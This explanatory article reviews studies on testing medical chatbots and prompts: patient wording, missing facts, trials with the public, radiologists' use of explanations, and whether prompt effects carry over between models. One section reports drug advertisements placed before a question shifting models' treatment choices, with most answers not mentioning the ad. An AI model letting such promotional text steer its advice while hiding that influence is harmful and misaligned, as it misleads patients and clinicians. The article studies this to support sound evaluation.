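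The models' answers varied from run to run, so the researchers reran the original messages and subtracted the variation they found. The table gives the remaining effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed toward less care | Wrongly changed toward less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
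| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had good answers from clinicians, so its values can be higher than those in the column before it.

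Colorful language had the largest effect, but this is one of the less reliable results. Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages for the first four rows, and a small model may change a fact along with the tone. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand, but the colorful ones were still 10% to 15% longer than the originals. Lower case is a cleaner test because simple software made the change and couldn't add or remove a symptom. Lower case still increased wrong advice to stay home by 4.6 points.

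Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the additional errors. A team that looked only at accuracy would have missed those errors. After most of the nine wording changes, the models were also more likely to wrongly advise women than men against seeing a clinician.

A second experiment presented 1,333 exam-style and skin disease cases as plain cases and in three formats based on conversation with a simulated patient. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7% on average when the text was altered. The researchers conclude that conversation makes the problem worse, but their results contradict this. The average loss was 7.5% for plain cases and 6.9% to 7.6% in the three conversational formats. The losses were also surprisingly similar for very different changes (on plain cases, 8.0% for capitals and 8.5% for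 removing gender). They may share a cause, such as a difference in how the researchers ran the original cases.

Clinicians may react to tone too, and sometimes they should, since a frightened message can be a sign of severe symptoms. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore compares models' treatment decisions with clinicians' decisions on the same altered cases. A hospital could do this on a small scale by showing a few clinicians the messages that changed its model's advice.

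### Missing facts, lay terms and suggested answers

Leaving out facts can do more harm than changing the tone, and patients often don't have the most important facts. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability* found that accuracy fell most when physical examination findings or test results were missing. Omitting symptoms or past illnesses had the next largest effect, and details such as age mattered less on simpler questions. A patient at home can describe a stomach ache but can't report what a doctor would feel when pressing on the abdomen. When a question depends on such findings, the best reply may be to recommend an examination.

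Suggested answers affect some models more than others. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o performed fairly well with different kinds of missing information, but its accuracy dropped when the prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively. The paper advises users to hedge such opinions, which is reasonable for a doctor who types "could this be gout?", but a clinic can't expect patients to do it. It would be better to tell the model to treat any suggested diagnosis as unconfirmed, then test whether this works both when the suggestion is wrong and when it is right.

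*Clinical prompts reshape LLM accuracy in otolaryngology* (Yesil, 2026) compared lay and medical wording of ear, nose and throat cases on ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cases came from 80 outpatients at two university hospitals and 40 published case reports. Each case had a physician's version in formal terms and a patient's version in lay language. Two specialists graded the answers and agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.855).

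The patient versions lowered scores for history, symptoms and main diagnosis, with p-values below 0.001. Yesil writes that raw patient descriptions "slash" accuracy but doesn't give the accuracy for either version, and a small p-value doesn't mean a large difference. The article reports percentages by case difficulty instead, with the main diagnosis right in 54.6% of moderately complex cases and 28.7% of complex ones. It's also unclear whether the two versions contained the same facts. If the physician's version included examination findings that the patient's version lacked, the lower scores may have little to do with vocabulary.

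### A drug advertisement before the question

Text that neither the patient nor the clinician wrote can also affect a model's answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test that Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians, either alone or after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The patient and the treatment options stayed the same.

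Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

The effect varied widely between companies. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss physician's summary of the study, gives an increase of more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. In the chest X-ray test, Gemini 3 Pro almost completely ignored unrelated reports about knees and brains, but an advertisement for one of the drugs under consideration is much closer to the question, which probably makes it harder to ignore.

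The advertisements mostly shifted the choice among acceptable treatments and did not clearly increase recommendations for unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. A test that scores agreement with guidelines would therefore not detect the effect. Reading the explanations wouldn't reliably reveal it either, because only 29.9% of the written answers in a subset mentioned the advertisement. When models chose the advertised drug, they repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers.

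Each conversation in the study had one advertisement and one question, and the researchers didn't test specialized medical tools or measure effects on prescriptions. A hospital can still easily run the same comparison on promotional text that might reach its model, such as a company leaflet found by a web search.

The user's own wording may offer some protection. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a test outside medicine, a 30-token request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all 12 models. But the request didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, and it would need to be tested on drug recommendations before anyone relied on it there.

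### Building a test set from patients' messages

The best source of realistic wording is real messages, used with permission and with identifying details removed. A hospital could build its test set like this:

1. Have clinicians list the medical facts in each message and agree on the right reply, including "ask for more information" where a deciding fact is missing.
2. Write a tidy version with the same facts. The difference in scores between the two versions is then the cost of the patient's wording.
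3. Make further versions that each change one thing, such as spelling, tone or a suggested answer, and have a clinician confirm that the facts are unchanged.
4. Run the original message at least twice, to measure how often the advice changes by chance.
5. Count changes toward less care and toward more care separately.

Real messages often combine several of these problems, so the test should include the original messages as well as the single-change versions. When the team splits its cases into one group for choosing a prompt and another for the final test, all versions of a message should go in the same group.

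### When members of the public use the chatbot

Even tests with realistic messages leave out how the user reads the reply, perhaps asks another question, and decides what to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, as if they were the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant.

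The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. They collected 600 responses per group in 2024. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone (%) | Relevant condition came up in conversation with a user (%) | Chose the right level of care, alone (%) |
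|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

After using these models, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the level of care and significantly better on conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. Most people in that group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service website.

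On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell from 95% when the researchers pasted in the scenario to 69% when a person described it (middle column). It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so the larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

The scoring exaggerates the gap in naming conditions, though. It favors long lists, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while the models suggested 2.21 per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The level of care is a fairer comparison because it has only one right answer. On their own, the models averaged 56.3% on it, about 12 points more than the people who used them, but the difference was not significant for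 Llama 3.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. The first message left out necessary information in 16 of them, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

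These findings suggest testing prompts that tell the model to ask about missing symptoms before giving advice and to end with one clear recommendation about where to go. The trial can't show whether either instruction would help, because it compared models, not prompts. The models are also old by December 2026 standards, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants weren't ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more fully or be too frightened to do so.

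### Simulated users and the size of a trial

A language model playing the patient was a poor substitute for real participants in this study, though it is far cheaper than recruiting people. In that role, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the real participants did. It was also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, it chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none.

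Simulated results for a scenario only weakly predicted the real results for level of care, and didn't predict them at all for conditions. Scores on exam questions about the same illnesses were no better at predicting real results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. Simulated patients may still help find obvious faults, such as a chatbot that never asks a question, but a team shouldn't rely on them to choose between two prompts.

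A trial with real people needs many responses, because each person usually sees only one of the prompts and pairing can't remove the differences between people. With 600 responses per prompt and about 43% of them correct, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 600) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 8 points. It therefore makes sense to use written messages first to narrow the choice to two prompts, then compare those two in the trial with each other and with people's usual sources.

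### What radiologists did with explanations

Clinicians reading a model's advice face a similar problem, since they must decide when to follow it. Asking for visible reasoning can lower accuracy on clinical notes but could still be worthwhile if it helps readers catch mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions, either without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

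| Output | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no help (points, with 95% interval) | Followed correct advice (%) | Followed wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90 | 25–31 |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88 | 63–80 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94 | 30 |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was also correct.

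Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 7.2 points ahead of those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists using the reasoning to spot errors. The last column doesn't support that explanation, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone.

Some of the advantage came from better advice. The step-by-step prompt produced a correct diagnosis in one more of the 20 cases than the diagnosis-only prompt. If radiologists follow correct advice about 90% of the time, that case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. In the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and reasoning had no significant advantage. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether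 the advice was correct still favored reasoning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning itself helped. The groups were also small, with 23 to 30 radiologists in each.

There is clearer reason for caution with the list of five, because radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as its first choice at least 63% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. But the list was wrong in more cases than the other outputs were, and in some of those cases the wrong diagnosis may have been especially tempting.

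A cleaner experiment would give every group the same diagnoses and vary only the explanation. It would also include many more cases where the model is wrong. Only four of the step-by-step outputs had a wrong diagnosis, so the 30% figure comes from 23 radiologists reading the same four mistakes.

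## Checking whether a prompt effect holds for another model

Companies retire old models, so a hospital that has found a good prompt will eventually have to use it with a different model. "The effect holds" could mean that the prompt helps both models, that it helps them by a similar amount, or that it is the best prompt for both. Suppose prompt A adds 6 points to the first model's accuracy and 2 to the second's, while prompt B adds 4 points to each. Both prompts help both models, but A is better for the first model and B is better for the second.

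Medical statisticians face the same question when a treatment seems to work better in some patients than in others. They call the difference between the two effects an interaction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* distinguishes a quantitative interaction, where only the size of the benefit varies, from a qualitative one, where a treatment that helps one group is useless or harmful in another. A qualitative interaction is the bigger worry for a hospital changing models, because a prompt that helped the old model could make the new one worse.

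### Subtracting one effect from the other

The test is to run both prompts on both models with the same cases, calculate the effect of changing the prompt for each model, and subtract one effect from the other. The invented counts below show what happened to 400 cases when a new prompt replaced a plain one.

| | Model B: corrected | Model B: unchanged | Model B: spoiled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
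| Model A: corrected | 15 | 33 | 2 | 50 |
| Model A: unchanged | 14 | 297 | 19 | 330 |
| Model A: spoiled | 1 | 12 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 342 | 28 | 400 |

Model A gained 30 cases, or 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 11.5. Model B gained 2 cases, or 0.5 points, with a 95% interval of −3.2 to 4.2. Model A's gain was 7.0 points larger than Model B's.

To put an interval on that difference, count each corrected case as +1, each spoiled case as −1 and the rest as 0, then subtract model B's value from model A's for every case. The results add up to 28, and their squares add up to 90. The standard error is:

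√(90 − 28²/400) / 400 ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The interval is 7.0 ± 4.6 points (2.4 to 11.6), so the prompt helps model A more. If each model had been tested on its own 400 cases, the margin of error would have been about 5.5 points. These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

A common mistake is to compare models by checking whether the effect is statistically significant for each one separately. Suppose model B had gained 3.5 points, with an interval of −0.2 to 7.2. The effect would be significant for A and not for B, but the two effects would differ by only 4 points, which could easily be chance. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes this mistake in a well-known experiment on the hormone oxytocin. Oxytocin had a significant effect in a game about trust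 but not in a game about risk, and the researchers concluded, without testing the difference, that it acted specifically on trust.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the effect holds because the difference is not significant. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials are rarely large enough to detect interactions, so tests for them can give a false sense of consistency. With the rates in the invented example, a team would need about 350 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference, and about 1,400 for a 3.5-point difference.

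To show that an effect holds, a team has to decide in advance how large a difference it would accept, then check that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits to look for changes in a model's behavior. It also compares two samples from the same model, where a large difference would point to a fault in the test.

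### Ten ChatGPT models, three prompts

*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested prompts based on research into how people make decisions under uncertainty. The models were given 45 real messages from a website where people ask doctors about their symptoms. For each message, a model had to recommend emergency care, a non-emergency visit to a doctor, or self-care. Two physicians had agreed on the right answers.

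The default prompt defined the three options and asked the model to choose one. The "recognition-primed" prompt also told the model to check whether the case resembled a typical one, imagine carrying out the usual decision, and revise it if it wouldn't work. The "data-frame" prompt told the model to form an interpretation, look for details that didn't fit, and compare alternatives. Every model answered every case ten times with each prompt.

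| Model | Default (%) | Recognition-primed (change) | Data-frame (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | +5.4 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4 | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8 | +10.9 | +12.6 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 70.7 | +4.4 | +5.5 |
| o4 mini (reasoning) | 69.3 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| o4 mini high (reasoning) | 68.9 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 64.0 | +7.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking (reasoning) | 70.7 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
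| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (reasoning) | 52.0 | +1.1 | −0.2 |

The recognition-primed prompt raised the scores of nine of the ten models, but it was the best prompt for only six. GPT-5.1 gained about as much as the older models, but the benefit disappeared in GPT-5.2, so the gains did not shrink steadily in newer models.

The results by urgency help explain why. Averaged over all models, accuracy on the 13 self-care cases rose from 13.4% with the default prompt to 29.8% with the recognition-primed prompt and 24.6% with the data-frame prompt, while accuracy on the 30 non-emergency cases stayed between 82% and 83%. The prompts mostly worked by making models recommend self-care more often. GPT-5.1 Instant's accuracy on self-care cases rose from 5.4% to 33.1% with the recognition-primed prompt, but GPT-5.2 Instant's rose only from 0% to 3.1%. Kopka and Feufel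 suggest that GPT-5.2 has shifted toward recommending professional care and that prompting doesn't change this.

A prompt can also produce similar overall gains in two models by improving their accuracy on different types of cases, and a hospital that looked only at the totals would miss this difference. GPT-4.1 improved because its accuracy rose from 0% to 43.8% on self-care cases, even though it fell from 90% to 83.3% on non-emergency cases. GPT-4.1 mini still almost never recommended self-care and gained mainly on non-emergency cases.

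A program that always answered "non-emergency" would score 66.7%, about the same as the models' average with either new prompt (67.6% and 66.7%). The study had only two emergency cases, which is too few to show that the prompts are safe. With the data-frame prompt, GPT-4.1 got 4 of its 20 emergency answers wrong. The published intervals are too narrow because they treat ten answers to one message as ten separate cases. The gap between GPT-5.1 Instant's gain and GPT-5.2 Instant's small loss is about four messages out of 45. That gap is more believable because neither version of GPT-5.2 clearly improved with either prompt.

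The default prompt asked for no analysis, so some of the benefit may come from reasoning before answering, whatever the method. Kopka and Feufel argue against this because the reasoning models improved too. They report that reasoning models improved more than the others, with an odds ratio of 2.15 for the comparison with the recognition-primed prompt. But in percentage points, reasoning models gained less, with an average of 2.7 compared with 6.1 for the others. This discrepancy may be because the regression behind the odds ratio adjusts for differences between cases, or because the labels were switched. The percentages are easier to use for choosing a prompt, and they suggest that reasoning models had less to gain.

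### What 82 of 95 models can prove

Large studies often report how many models' scores changed in the same direction. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of 82 of 95 models on clinical text, and all 17 models in *ObGynLongBench* did worse with the full record than with the key evidence. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse, independently of the others, all 17 would do worse about once in 130,000 tries.

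Models are not independent, though. They answer the same questions and are marked by the same program, and many share training data or are versions of one another. Nine of the 17 models in *ObGynLongBench* are Qwen or Google models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of four-option questions, when two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. Testing a prompt on the best model from each of three companies therefore doesn't provide three fully independent checks.

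*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models forecast the same events, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors.

A standard formula shows how much correlation can matter. If the measured effects for n models all have a correlation of r with one another, they tell us as much about the average effect as this many independent models:

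n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between prompt effects, 95 models are equivalent to about three independent ones (95 / 29.2). The true correlation could be higher or lower, since Kim and colleagues measured shared wrong answers, not whether prompts affect models similarly.

The size of the effects is more informative than the count. In *ObGynLongBench*, every loss was far larger than the margin of error, so the direction is well established for those questions. But the losses ranged from 7.6 to 22.7 points, so the average would not reliably predict a new model's loss. In the study of clinical text, many changes were within a point or two of zero, and a tiny loss adds as much to the count of 82 as a loss of nearly 10 points.

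### One family, different effects

A prompt tested on one model may not have the same effect on others in its family, even though related models tend to make the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, show this. The table gives the change in score when a chain-of-thought prompt replaced a direct one.

| Qwen3 model | Built-in reasoning off | Built-in reasoning on |
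|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| 4B | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| 4B, July 2025 update | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| 30B | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| 32B | −6.5 | −6.6 |

The 30B and 32B models are almost the same size, but with reasoning off, the 30B model gained slightly and the 32B model lost 6.5 points. That gap is much too large to be chance. The 32B model lost almost the same amount with reasoning on, so it may have had trouble giving its answer in the required format after a written analysis. The other rows show that an update or a change in the reasoning setting can reverse a small effect.

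The Qwen3 family also affects the overall count. It accounts for 22 of the entries in the paper's table, many of them the same model with reasoning on and off, and for seven of the 13 gains. About 91% of the other entries did worse with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 68% of the Qwen3 entries. The overall figure of 86% therefore depends partly on how many versions of each model the researchers included.

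### The best prompt changes with the task too

A prompt's effect can carry over between models on one task but not on another. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested Medprompt, which combines similar solved examples, written reasoning and voting, on 36 textbook cases. It raised scores for choosing diagnostic tests by 19.9 points for GPT-4o, 17.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 13.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it lowered GPT-4o's score for listing possible diagnoses from 71.1% to 56.0%.

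Few of the differences were statistically significant, because about 30% of the cases were used as examples, which left fewer for the test. The score was the share of the correct options that the model selected, so a prompt could raise it just by making the model select more options.

Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, compared six kinds of prompt on 15 models, using pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. For each of 105 combinations of model and task, they recorded which kind of prompt ranked first:

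| Kind of prompt | Times ranked first |
|---|---|
| Series of linked questions | 37 |
| Three solved examples | 28 |
| One solved example | 13 |
| Vote over several chains of reasoning | 11 |
| Chain-of-thought with examples | 10 |
| No examples | 6 |

Linked questions, in which later questions depend on earlier answers, are a reasonable first choice for this work, but another kind of prompt ranked first in 65% of combinations. The kind of prompt explained between 0.2% and 35% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

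Prompt rankings are sometimes more stable. In tests by Jullien and colleagues on clinical trial reports, the prompts ranked in a consistent order by average F1 across model sizes, with and without extra training. This may be because a good prompt has fewer ways to fail on a single, well-defined kind of task.

### How a fixed prompt can change a ranking

Benchmarks still commonly use one prompt for every model, which can skew the comparison if prompts help some models more than others. For *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues used each benchmark's original prompt where one existed, and otherwise a standard or adapted one.

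Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured the effect of this choice by testing six models on seven benchmarks, first with a fixed prompt that didn't ask for reasoning and then with four alternatives. For two of the alternatives, software chose examples or rewrote instructions separately for each model. When each model had its best prompt, the models' ranking changed on five benchmarks. Four of the seven benchmarks came from MedHELM, the collection of medical tests. The table gives accuracy on those four with the fixed prompt and with the best of all five prompts.

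| Benchmark | o3 Mini (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench (calculations) | 34.0 → 34.7 | 21.0 → 35.3 | 18.8 → 27.0 | 11.3 → 22.5 |
| Medec (errors in clinical text) | 68.7 → 69.2 | 62.8 → 62.8 | 58.0 → 59.8 | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| HeadQA (exam questions) | 89.3 → 90.9 | 91.2 → 92.2 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 85.4 → 86.2 |
| MedBullets (exam questions) | 81.2 → 82.5 | 64.9 → 72.7 | 71.1 → 73.4 | 60.7 → 68.5 |

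On MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 13 points behind o3 Mini with the fixed prompt to 0.6 points ahead. That lead is well within the margin of error, so the two models were effectively tied. A hospital that relied on the fixed prompt would have believed that o3 Mini was far better at medical calculations. On Medec, Llama 3.3 70B rose from fifth to third. The order of the six models didn't change on either set of exam questions.

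This is probably because only o3 Mini, a reasoning model, worked through the calculations without being asked for steps. Across all models and benchmarks, the average score was 60.5% with the fixed prompt and 66.2% with a simple request for steps. The automatically tuned prompts scored about the same as the request for steps, but they added around 1,800 tokens to every question, compared with 164 for the request.

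The July 2025 update of Qwen3-4B had the largest overall gain, 12.6 points. With reasoning off, it also gained the most from chain-of-thought prompting in the study by Wu and colleagues, so other small models may benefit less. The best-of-five scores are slightly too high because luck partly determines which of the five scores highest.

A change in how models rank can be due to chance. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models, or 15 pairs, on 1,497 questions. Five pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterward. The order of the other 12 pairs could easily change with a new sample of questions, even under the same prompt.

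How a hospital should compare models depends on who will write the prompts. If its engineers will, they should tune a prompt for each model with the same effort and number of attempts, then compare the results on new cases. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), a study of templates for specialist consultations, tuned prompts this way, using the same software and 20 templates for each model. If doctors will type their own questions, it makes more sense to compare the models on a range of ordinary wordings.

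### When to test again

When the model version changes, even if the name barely does, the hospital should retest both its current prompt and a plain one. In Kopka and Feufel's test, accuracy with the recognition-primed prompt fell from 74.7% on GPT-5.1 Thinking to 53.1% on GPT-5.2 Thinking. Accuracy with the default prompt fell almost as much, from 70.7% to 52.0%, which suggests that the recognition-primed prompt was not the main cause of the drop. If the hospital saves the old model's answers to both prompts, it can still make this comparison after the company has withdrawn that model.

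The same applies when someone changes the reasoning setting or the provider changes the default. Recording the exact model version and reasoning setting with every test result is worthwhile, because a product's name may stay the same when either changes.

Abbreviations, note layouts and documentation habits differ between hospitals and languages. In the study by Spaanderman and colleagues, the best result for reports on soft-tissue tumors was 0.76 in English and 0.70 in Dutch, and a different model scored highest in each language. Language may not be the cause, because the English and Dutch reports may also have come from different hospitals, and human readers agreed less on the Dutch ones (0.68 against 0.73). Whatever the cause, the score on one set of reports did not predict the score on the other well. A hospital that borrows a prompt should test it on its own notes, labeled by its own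 clinicians.

When a guideline changes, both the prompt and the answer key have to change. Clinicians should first find the test cases whose correct answer has changed, and write more if there are only a few. The team can then test the model on those cases and a sample of the others, once with the old guideline text and once with the new. If the model still gives the old answer when the prompt contains the new text, it may be relying on what it learned in training, and the prompt may need to state that the recommendation has changed.
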